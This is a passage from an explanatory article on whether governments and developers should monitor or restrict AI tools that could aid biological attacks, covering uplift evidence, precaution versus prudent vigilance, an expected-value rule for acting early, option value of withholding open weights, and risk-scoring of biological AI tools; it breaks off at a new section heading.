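# Monitoring and prevention as responses to AI-enabled biological threats

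## What monitoring and prevention mean for biological risks from AI

Biological weapons are pathogens or toxins that people use deliberately to cause disease or death. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make such weapons easier to build and more harmful. Governments and companies can respond to this risk before an attack in broadly two ways. Monitoring means watching the risk while leaving AI tools, data and laboratory materials available until a sign of danger appears. Prevention means restricting any of these beforehand. Most policies combine the two, and much of the disagreement is about which risks allow time to wait for evidence before restricting access.

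People feared deliberate disease long before AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable of more than 50 experts in June 2025, includes a short history. Major powers ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and in 1972 states agreed an international ban, the Biological Weapons Convention. A cult in the United States carried out a poisoning in 1984, and someone posted anthrax through the American mail in 2001. Most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising a pathogen is complicated. This complexity has protected the public by accident, and the worry is largely that AI will weaken that protection.

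Restriction is awkward because biology is "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge and techniques that serve medicine also serve an attacker. A model that reasons well about how a virus behaves is useful to someone designing a vaccine, and it might be useful to someone who wants to cause harm for the same reason.

### From intention to release

AI could affect some parts of a biological attack much more than others. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, divides the process into a planning phase, done on paper or on a screen, and a physical phase. The planning phase begins with ideation, when someone decides to pursue a biological weapon and perhaps settles on a type and a target. The person then gathers scientific information, looks for procedures and suppliers, and works out the logistics. Some attackers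 would also try to design new properties into a pathogen or toxin, but anyone content with a known agent can skip this step. The physical phase starts with acquiring equipment, supplies and biological material, continues with production (experiments, growing the agent and turning it into a weapon), and ends in release. If the agent passes from person to person, it then spreads on its own. Batalis adds that real projects go back and repeat steps because laboratory work often fails the first time.

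AI might matter as early as ideation. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, observed that merely believing a chatbot lowers the barriers could draw in people who had assumed that such weapons were beyond them. In planning, a chatbot can put technical language into plain words and gather scattered information, although much of that information is already in journals, online courses and videos. Specialised biological models become relevant at the design step. At the acquisition stage, the concern is that AI could help someone get past the controls on materials, which RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, treats as a separate category of risk in a podcast. In production, AI could help with working out why an experiment failed and with automation. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence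 on AI risks, notes that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, are becoming more useful. People are still essential there for oversight and implementation, but partial automation may spread skills that used to be scarce. AI would contribute to release mostly at the planning stage, when an attacker collects operational information.

Biological threats from AI have a digital stage and a laboratory stage, and a digital design harms nobody until someone produces it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, similarly argues in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker who has obtained answers from a chatbot has done only a small part of the work, and still has to find materials, make and test the agent, and release it. People who think the danger is modest tend to rely on this argument, and they cite tacit knowledge, the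 practical skill that a person learns at the bench and that written instructions convey badly.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may give a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that one determined person can get through difficult practical work, but Batalis noted in 2023 that chemical synthesis is fairly straightforward compared with biological experimentation. The case therefore counts against treating the need for tacit knowledge as a guarantee of safety, but it does not establish how much of a barrier that need remains in biology.

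### General-purpose models, biological AI tools and uplift

Two kinds of AI system come up in these debates, and they raise different worries. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, handles many kinds of task, including biology. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological properties. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe such tools as "narrow but highly capable". The best known, DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Some writers use the term "biological design tool", but Batalis avoids it because many relevant models make predictions without designing anything.

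General-purpose models mainly affect how many people could attempt an attack, while biological AI tools mainly affect how bad the worst attack could be. The usual shorthand is that the models lower the barriers and the tools raise the ceiling. Someone with little training gains most from patient explanation, and is also more likely to pursue a known agent than a new one. A trained scientist doesn't need the explanation, but might use a biological AI tool to search many possible designs faster or to find designs that would have been very hard to reach by hand.

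This division is a guide to who gains what, but it has become less sharp. In 2023 Batalis judged that novices were unlikely to use biological AI tools successfully, because the tools required both scientific and programming knowledge, and that chatbots able to operate them for a beginner were not yet mature. By 2025 participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable were worried about such combinations, with several systems linked into one workflow. General-purpose models have also improved considerably. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, states that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. This judgement is much stronger than Batalis's, but it concerns guidance rather than finished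 weapons.

The benefit of such help is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than with the other resources available, such as the internet. If a chatbot gives a worrying answer that the same person would have found in a textbook that afternoon, the uplift is close to nothing. If it saves the person months of failed attempts, the uplift may be large even though each answer looks unremarkable. Uplift also depends on the task and the person. A novice who writes a better plan with AI may still have had no uplift in production.

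Researchers find it hard to measure how much AI adds to biological risk. Biological data are uneven, results vary from one setting to another, and the outcome depends on equipment, materials and laboratory skill as well as on information. The early trials, published in 2024, found that AI gave at most a small uplift, but they tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Participants in the roundtable complained that research shaping policy thinking in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. They also warned against overconfidence in either direction, such as mistaking an impressive output for a real capability or assuming that today's bottlenecks will remain.

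### Monitoring, prevention and preparedness

Monitoring and prevention differ in whether they restrict legitimate scientists before there is any evidence of harm. Under monitoring, someone gathers evidence about the risk, and restrictions follow only if a stated sign, called a trigger, appears. Prevention blocks some activities or requires approval for them from the start. For example, a model may refuse certain questions, a dataset may be open only to approved researchers, or a supplier may not send a material to an unknown address.

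Preparedness is the capacity to detect and contain an outbreak and treat the sick once prevention has failed. Like monitoring, it does not restrict research, but it serves to limit the damage of an attack, while monitoring is used to decide when to tighten the rules. The Commission's list of investments includes disease surveillance, diagnostics, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Some roundtable participants called such capacity "no-regret" because it is useful against many threats, whether or not AI contributed to them.

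Published strategies do not always separate prevention, monitoring and preparedness. RAND (2026), announcing its report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, lists nine measures against a high-consequence attack. Four are preventive, of which three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools and one expands the screening of products and customers for biological materials. Two others, watching how people use AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments, are monitoring. The remaining three are early warning, attribution (finding out where an agent came from and who was responsible) and rapid response to an outbreak, which are mostly preparedness. RAND also expects these three to deter attacks, and Batalis explains how that could work. An attacker who expects the outbreak to die out, or expects to be caught,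 may drop the plan at the ideation stage, so good preparedness can indirectly prevent some attacks without restricting anyone.

"Monitoring" covers three different activities. One is monitoring AI capabilities, in which developers and outside evaluators test what a model can do, ideally before its release. This can give the earliest warning because it can be done before there is any attacker, but that also means it provides no information about whether anyone intends harm.

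Monitoring the use of AI systems comes closer to detecting intent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what people ask, look for unusual patterns, and help investigators if something goes wrong. Once a developer releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, people can run it on their own machines without the developer seeing how they use it, and the developer cannot recall it. Monitoring therefore requires a small restriction on access, because somebody has to keep the model on a server and, usually, ask users to log in. Chatbot companies normally work this way, but it would be a real change for an academic group that has always given its tools away.

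Health authorities do the third kind of monitoring when they watch for outbreaks through hospital reports, laboratory tests and environmental sampling. This provides evidence of actual disease, which capability tests and usage logs cannot, but only after a release has happened. Authorities can use the evidence to contain the outbreak and to argue for restrictions to prevent another. A country might be very good at detecting outbreaks and still not know what the newest AI models can do, so a promise to "monitor the risk" means little unless it specifies what will be monitored.

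Synthesis screening has elements of both monitoring and prevention. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order check each order and the customer who placed it for signs of danger. Batalis distinguishes monitoring from screening by how the supplier uses the information. A supplier monitors its customers when it records who they are and what they do, and screens them when it uses those records to decide whether they may complete a purchase. Screening counts as prevention because it can stop an order before anyone is harmed. The same distinction applies to chatbots. A filter that flags a suspicious request for later review is monitoring, and one that blocks the answer is prevention, even if the software is otherwise identical.

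Honest customers bear some of the burden of screening, even when the supplier approves all their orders. The supplier has to establish that customers are who they claim to be, have suitable credentials, and have a valid need. Batalis notes that these checks can be slow and expensive, and that they can go badly for start-ups and small foreign institutes whose names a supplier does not recognise.

### Proportionality, and why one rule for everything fits badly

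A proportionate measure is no more restrictive than the size, likelihood and reversibility of the risk justify. If a government required a licence for every protein model, a university group predicting the shape of a harmless enzyme would need the same permission as a group whose model predicts how well a virus escapes the immune system. If the government had no rules for protein models, the second group could publish its model without any review, and the release could not be undone. Neither policy is proportionate, because neither depends on what the particular model can do.

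Managed access lies between the two, giving users different levels of access to a tool according to its risk and their verified legitimacy. Guerra describes RAND's aim as "managed access and not blanket prohibitions" and cites human genome data, which researchers can obtain through such arrangements without the data being public. But Batalis says it is an open question which biological AI tools should have access controls, because a general tool for generating protein structures can also be misused, even if its dangers are less obvious than those of a tool for predicting how a pathogen spreads.

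Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on when it is imposed. In a paper for the roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute mentions a proposal to license particularly high-risk biological AI tools, but only if and when such capabilities clearly emerge. This approach relies on monitoring until there is a clear need for prevention. RAND favors acting earlier because some safeguards take years to build and test, so waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a period with no protection against an existing capability. A restriction can be proportionate before the danger arrives if its burden is small enough and it would otherwise come too late.

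It would be difficult to find one rule that covers all AI in biology, if only because there are so many tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

The same restriction can reduce the usefulness of some systems much more than others. A chatbot that declines to discuss past biological attacks or public health weaknesses remains about as useful to most of its users. Biological AI tools are designed to help people understand and redesign living systems, and an attacker would exploit that same ability, so a safeguard that removes the danger may also remove the usefulness. Developers also differ in their ability to comply. Many biological AI tools come from academic groups that publish their work openly and often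 lack the money to run a secure service. A rule requiring a secure service might have little effect on a large AI company but push such a group into giving up its tool.

Attackers differ at least as much. Cutting off information or materials may be enough to stop a lone individual with few resources, and RAND's strategy relies on that. RAND does not expect model safeguards alone to slow a state with a weapons programme, which has its own scientists and suppliers. Against a state, RAND puts more weight on early detection and attribution, so that the state's leaders would have to expect that the attack might fail and that others would trace it to them.

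## When to wait for evidence and when to act first

Governments seldom have good evidence about a new AI capability when restricting it would help most. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may impose ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

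Evidence comes especially slowly in biology. Testing directly whether AI helps people make weapons risks breaking national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers usually measure how much it helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. States classify much of the relevant data, and developers do not publish everything they know about their models. Testing also lags, as participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable complained, and this makes it hard to set a credible baseline and notice change. Some of these gaps would remain however long a government waited, which weakens the case for waiting.

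Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma without recommending a policy. Earlier disputes over the environment and biotechnology produced several general answers to it.

### Precaution, and the risks that precautions carry

The best known of these answers is the precautionary principle. Its strong form requires people who want to take a potentially harmful action to show that it is safe when the likelihood or severity of the harm is uncertain. The principle developed mainly in European debates about the environment and genetically modified food, and some legal systems, including the European Union's, require regulators to apply it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a milder form, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage, as long as those measures are cost-effective.

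Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a developer would have to show, before releasing a protein model, that nobody could use it to cause harm. No test could establish that, so the principle would hold back harmless tools along with dangerous ones.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks too. Holding back a biological model may delay a vaccine, and people may die without it. A rule against taking any step until it is shown to be safe would therefore forbid the restriction as well, leaving no permissible option. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they focus on some risks, often new or vivid ones, and neglect others.

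The objection shows that the strong form fails as a general rule, but it does not show that the risks of restricting and not restricting are equal. A few months' delay to one research tool is a much smaller loss than an epidemic, and Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes. Under his argument, regulators must count the harm a restriction would do as well as the harm it would prevent.

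Putting the burden of proof on the developer can be reasonable when the restriction has few downsides. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, but a filter on a narrow set of questions leaves most users unaffected, so the companies would lose little if the precaution proved unnecessary.

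Some writers prefer the opposite presumption, which they call the proactionary principle. They would treat an emerging biotechnology as safe and beneficial until those who want to slow it down show otherwise. They appeal to intellectual freedom, economic growth and better health, and most of them accept some oversight. The presumption works tolerably well when the first accidents are small, but if an agent spreads from person to person, it might take an epidemic to prove that it is dangerous.

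### Prudent vigilance

In 2010, the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues rejected both presumptions. That May, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its scientists had built a bacterial genome from chemical parts and put it into a cell of another species, where it copied itself. President Obama then asked for a review of synthetic biology, the field that tries to engineer organisms with new functions. The commission's report, *New Directions* (2010), proposed "prudent vigilance" as a middle course. Authorities would assess likely benefits and risks before and after a project begins, keep assessing as the technology spreads, and limit its use when necessary.

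The commission recommended neither a moratorium nor a new agency, mainly because it considered synthetic biology an extension of genetic engineering, without radically new risks, and thought existing regulators were well placed to watch the field. It asked the White House to coordinate a continuing review. It also endorsed "regulatory parsimony", meaning only as much oversight as justice, fairness, security and safety require. It warned that undue restriction might reduce security by preventing researchers from developing safeguards.

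Environmental groups criticised the commission's recommendations. In *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology*, Hoffman (2010) called prudent vigilance a poor substitute for precaution. In *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology*, Darnovsky (2010) reported that 58 public interest organisations from 22 countries had signed a letter calling the recommendations "deeply flawed". Three of the critical groups complained that "business as usual" had won.

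That complaint is incomplete, because the commission also wanted a risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism into the environment, with limited exceptions. Its reason was that organisms may evolve or change after release. It also suggested that scientists could design organisms with limited lifespans. Prudent vigilance thus included both monitoring the whole field and taking preventive measures before release, the step that would be hardest to undo.

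The approach only partly fits AI. The commission relied on existing oversight, much of which applied to scientists who took public money or companies that needed approval to sell a product. A group that trains and publishes a biological model may not take public money or need approval. The commission's definition also leaves open what would make a limit "necessary", and without a trigger set in advance, officials can keep watching a growing risk indefinitely without acting.

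### The five questions

The precautionary and proactionary principles each apply a single burden of proof to every case. The alternative is to ask the same five questions about each risk and set the burden of proof according to the answers.

If the harm is limited and likely to recur, authorities can learn from the first few cases and tighten the rules afterwards, which favours monitoring. Prevention is favoured when the first case could be a pandemic, because the harm would be too great to learn that way. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people if it took off, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

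Prevention is easier to justify when a dangerous capability is close or already present. When it is distant, monitoring is the better choice, because a restriction would burden researchers for years before it protected anyone, and the danger might eventually take a different form. Expert judgements of how near these capabilities are have changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Two years later, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found real uplift, mostly in digital tasks, while physical laboratory work remained a substantial barrier. It also noted that no published study had yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation. Some capabilities may therefore be near enough to restrict while others still call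 for monitoring.

Whether to wait for evidence depends partly on whether a release can be reversed. A company that can close an account or withdraw a feature can correct a mistake, so it has more room to wait. Open model weights and dangerous findings cannot be recalled once they are published, so any prevention has to come before publication.

A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough for safeguards to be working when the danger arrives. The choice between monitoring and prevention therefore depends partly on how long a safeguard takes to set up, even when the evidence is the same. A developer who can add a filter within weeks can reasonably wait for a test result, but a government that needs new legislation, software and inspectors may have to act before that result is available.

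The more harm a restriction would do, the stronger the case for monitoring over prevention. Such harm includes abandoned research, delayed treatments, refusals of honest users and any obstruction of defensive work.

No single factor determines whether to wait for evidence or act first. Monitoring may be the right response to a severe harm if it is distant and would give years of notice, and a less severe harm may justify a restriction that imposes almost no burden.

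### A rule for acting a year early

A simple calculation can combine most of these answers. Suppose a government could bring a safeguard into force now or wait another year. Let h be the chance that the dangerous capability appears during that year, t the response lag in years, d the yearly risk that the safeguard removes, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. If the capability appears while the safeguard is not in force, the public goes unprotected for t years and in each of them runs an extra risk d of losing L. Acting a year early is therefore worthwhile if

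cost of acting a year early < h × t × d × L

Take d = 1.1 percentage points (0.011) and L = 100,000 deaths, with h = 0.3 and t = 2 chosen purely for illustration. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 2 × 0.011 × 100,000, or 660 expected deaths. If the response lag is six months (t = 0.5) instead of two years, the figure falls to 165.

"Expected" here means an average over many similar situations. With the two-year figures, waiting adds about a 0.7% chance of an epidemic, so in more than 99 of 100 such situations the government would wait and no epidemic would result. The fact that a government has waited safely is therefore only weak evidence that waiting was right.

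Cutting the lag from two years to six months removes three quarters of the benefit of acting early. A government can therefore make waiting safer without restricting anyone, for example by drafting the rules, testing the screening software and settling who has the power to decide.

The rule assumes that the safeguard works from the start of the year, so that acting early gains the whole of t. If the government only begins to build the safeguard then, the gain is smaller. The lag t also has to include the time before anyone notices the capability, so poor monitoring makes it longer. The value of d depends on how well the safeguard works as well as on how dangerous the capability is, so a restriction that attackers can easily get around has a d close to zero, however serious the threat.

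### Where the numbers come from

The value of d comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how it would change under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards, the median was 0.4%, which is 1.1 percentage points lower than 1.5%, so d is 1.1 points.

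However, the two figures come from different scenarios. The experts gave 0.4% for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and 1.25% for the same world without safeguards. The difference is 0.85 percentage points. The rule then gives 510 expected deaths for a two-year lag and about 128 for a six-month lag, so 660 and 165 are somewhat too high.

The 0.4% also assumes that several measures are adopted together. Developers of the most capable models would keep the weights closed and protect the models against prompts meant to bypass their safeguards, and the major economies would require synthesis screening. Anyone who uses 0.85 points for d should compare it with the cost of all these measures, because the figure doesn't show what any one of them would achieve.

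Surveys of this kind have other weaknesses. The institute recruited partly from workshops and think tanks concerned with AI and biosecurity, whose members may be more worried than other biologists. The difference between two group medians may not match the effect that any respondent expects from the safeguards. Expected loss should also be calculated from the mean estimate, which a few very high answers can pull well above the median.

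Most of the experts also misjudged when AI would match the top virology team. They did not expect it until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. For that capability, h is no longer a forecast. This does not show that the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because doing well on a written test is very different from causing an epidemic.

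A later survey supports this caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters, some of them virologists, about a randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the virology test. The two surveys used different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so their results are only loosely comparable. When the forecasters learned that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI, the median fell to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their initial answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

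Righetti instead calculated his estimates by multiplying the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, would try, and would avoid being stopped, and then by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. He concluded that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and operational planning might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody introduced further safeguards. Eleven experts and superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates imply about 6,000.

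The table applies the rule to all these estimates, with h held at 0.3. The last three rows optimistically assume that safeguards would remove all of the added risk.

| Basis for the estimate | Expected deaths avoided per year of protection (d × L) | Value of acting a year early, two-year lag | Value of acting a year early, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, mixed scenarios (1.5% to 0.4%) | 1,100 | 660 | 165 |
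| Forecasting Research Institute, same scenario (1.25% to 0.4%) | 850 | 510 | 128 |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold uplift (0.7% to 0.3%) | 400 | 240 | 60 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Righetti's own estimate | 12,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |

Most of the gap between Righetti's estimate and the surveys' comes from L, the number of deaths per epidemic. His increase in yearly probability is about 0.85 percentage points, the same as the comparable survey figure, although he considers only lone attackers. The surveys set a threshold of 100,000 deaths, so using that number for L treats every epidemic as if it only just met the threshold.

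Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that value, even the lowest figure in the table would justify spending about $500 million for a year of early protection, while a restriction costing $50 billion a year would be justified only under his own estimate with a two-year lag. Cheap safeguards therefore look worthwhile across a wide range of views about the danger, but whether expensive ones are worthwhile depends on which experts are right. All the figures scale with h, however, and would be a tenth as large if the capability had only a 3% chance of appearing within the year.

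### Open weights and the value of keeping options open

The rule depends on the lag ending. After a release with open weights, it may never end, because users keep their copies and can remove the safeguards. If the danger lasted 20 years, the like-for-like figure would rise from 510 to 5,100 expected deaths, and with no end date it would grow without limit. The year-by-year comparison also fails, because a government that waits a year to restrict a published model no longer has the same choice.

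An open release can still be acceptable. Synthesis screening and vaccines can reduce the risk even after people have downloaded a model, and withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. The risk may also decline eventually. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on earlier forecasts in which both superforecasters and specialists expected the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, and to decline in the long run after 2050. But because an open release is permanent, the decision requires estimating all the harm that might follow, not just the harm during one response lag.

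In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of wild land, and Claude Henry separately studied irreversible investments. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to take a step that cannot be reversed. The reversible choice has an extra "option value" because it lets the person use the new information. This holds even for someone with no particular dislike of risk.

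As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and publishing it would do 10 units of good, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and publishing it would do 60 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units on average. If the developer instead spends a year testing, which reduces the benefit to 9 units, and publishes only if the model proves safe, the average is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units. Waiting is much better, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

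The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the tests reveal nothing and the developer publishes anyway, waiting yields only 2.1 units, less than publishing at once. With these numbers, the tests only need to catch a dangerous model more than 15% of the time for waiting to be better, assuming they never flag a safe model as dangerous. Option value therefore supports a temporary hold with a definite programme of testing, but gives little support to an indefinite hold without investigation.

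Opponents of regulation can use the same argument, since restrictions also have effects that are hard to undo. A research group that loses its funding may break up, and repealing a rule does not help a patient who died while it delayed a treatment. Arrow, Fisher and Henry give a reason to favour whichever course leaves more room for correction, whether or not that course is regulation. Keeping a model on a server for a year usually leaves more room than publishing its weights, because the developer can still publish them later. The case is weaker for a broad licensing system that would take years to build and might be politically hard to dismantle.

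## Sorting tools, threats and attackers by risk

A government cannot investigate every biological AI tool, pathogen and possible attacker in depth, so analysts first sort them by risk to choose which to examine closely. Simple shortcuts for this, such as computing-power thresholds, work badly. Some rules for general-purpose AI models apply only above a certain threshold, on the assumption that models trained with more computing power are more capable. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether this assumption holds for biological AI tools. Many of these tools need only modest computing power, so a threshold high enough to spare small laboratories could miss the high-risk ones.

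Analysts have sorted risks by tool, by the biological change someone might use a tool to make, and by attacker. The choice affects who can act on the result. A score for a tool gives its developer a reason to act, while an analysis of attackers is more useful to a security agency or a company that sells laboratory materials.

### Scoring the tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which is meant to identify the tools that most need deeper assessment. Zakaria (2026) sets out the method in six steps in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe.

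The researchers first divided the field into eight categories. Four cover the design of proteins, small biological molecules, genomes, and viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists adapt to carry genes into cells. Two cover predicting the properties of pathogens and predicting how pathogens interact with their hosts. The last two are models of the immune system, including those for vaccine design, and software that plans, simulates or automates experiments.

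They then searched for tools in each category and found 1,131: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a total of 1,107.) Of the tools found, 367 appeared to have capabilities at the frontier of the field. Assessing all of them closely would have taken too long, so the researchers chose 57 that covered a variety of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

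For each of the 57 tools, the researchers recorded when and where it was released and which steps on the path to a weapon it might affect. They assessed what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it. They combined these judgements into a score that placed the tool in one of three bands.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor to the Index, reports that the Index rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber. The remaining 29 required no immediate action. The Index recommends action on Red tools, though not necessarily a ban or even a restriction. For Amber tools, it recommends considering action after a follow-up assessment of each case. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools urgently and in greater depth, including "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately look for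 ways to misuse a tool. Other recommendations include reassessing the field periodically and investing in technical safeguards and oversight.

### Two invented tools

In a simplified example of this kind of scoring, an assessor gives each tool 1 to 3 points each for misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, then multiplies the three numbers. Tools that score 18 or more are Red, and those that score 10 to 17 are Amber. These scales and cut-offs are invented and are not those of the Index.

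Tool A predicts how changes to a virus would affect its behaviour. It is a research prototype that takes some effort to run, but anyone can download it. Tool B predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins, and is polished, popular and equally easy to download. The table also shows how Tool A would score if its developer gave it only to approved researchers. The last column gives the sum of the points instead of their product, with Red starting at 8 and Amber at 7.

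| Tool | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Points multiplied | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, free to download | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 (Red) | 8 (Red) |
| Tool A, approved researchers only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 (no immediate action) | 6 (no immediate action) |
| Tool B, free to download | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 (no immediate action) | 7 (Amber) |

Tool B moves into the Amber band when the assessor adds the points, although the tool hasn't changed. Addition lets maturity and availability make up for a lack of dangerous capability, so a popular and fairly harmless tool can get undue attention. Multiplication prevents most of this, but it treats the points as real quantities, and nobody has shown that a tool with 3 points for capability is three times as dangerous as a tool with 1.

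Tool A drops from Red to the lowest band once its developer restricts access. This is reasonable as long as the restriction holds, but the tool is as capable as before. If someone leaked the model's parameters, the score would return to 18 at once, and the developer could not undo the leak. A tool like this needs continued monitoring and good security even though its composite score is low, so officials would do better to see the separate scores than only the colour.

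### Reading the Index's results

The 13 Red tools are 23% of the 57, but the share among all 1,131 is probably lower because the researchers deliberately chose advanced tools with a range of misuse-relevant capabilities. The Index does not estimate that overall share, though people sometimes quote the 23% as if almost a quarter of all biological AI tools were dangerous.

According to Bengio and colleagues, eight of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Access controls can no longer do much good for those eight, because anyone who wants a copy may already have one. Their developers can still withhold more capable successors, and authorities can strengthen the checks that an attacker would meet later, such as those on laboratory materials. Restricting access to the other five may still be useful. The appropriate response to a Red score therefore depends on whether the release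 can be reversed, which is one of the five questions for choosing between monitoring and prevention.

The high proportion of open tools among the Red ones is weaker evidence than it seems, because availability counts towards the composite score and so makes open tools more likely to be rated Red. The 61.5% is also not comparable with the Index's finding that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open-source component, because a tool with one open component may not be fully open.

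The Index also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were holding back their most dangerous work, the more capable tools would tend to be harder to get. With only 57 tools, a weak tendency could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a strong one. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% (about 11) had any safeguards.

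Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's strategy, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that companies already restrict many of the tools and data used in drug development because they are proprietary. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. Commercial secrecy has therefore provided some accidental protection, but it doesn't cover work that groups publish for other scientists to use.

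### Scoring the biological change

Several tools might help someone make the same dangerous change to a virus, and one tool might help with many changes. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, published in February 2026, scores the changes instead of the tools. For each of five viral functions, it scores how much harm a change could do and how much skill someone would need to make it, first without AI and then with it.

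Comparing the two skill scores shows how much AI contributes, separately from how dangerous the change is. Suppose two changes would do equal harm. Without AI, the first would take an experienced team of specialists, but with AI a single trained scientist could attempt it. A competent technician could make the second with or without AI. The second change is easier and may be the more urgent threat, but restricting AI tools would do little about it. Controls on materials or better treatments would be more useful. For the first change, restricting the tools could preserve the need for a specialist team.

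This approach also works better when new software appears. If a developer releases a better model, assessors only need to check whether it reduces the skill needed for any of the five alterations. The score can also reflect the combined effect of several tools used in sequence, which a separate score for each tool would miss.

A regulator cannot tell from a score for a biological change who should act. The score may show that AI has made the change easier, but not which of a dozen tools was responsible or whether removing one would help while the others remained available. The method also covers only viruses, not bacteria or toxins. The score for skill with AI will probably go out of date faster than the score for harm, because AI models change much faster than the effects of a disease.

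Assessors also have to judge how well the tools work outside the conditions in which developers tested them. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review of recent developments by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at handling cases unlike their training data. A tool described as predicting a dangerous property may therefore reduce the skill an attacker needs by less than the description suggests. An attacker who can't recognise a bad prediction could even lose time by following it.

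### Following the path to harm

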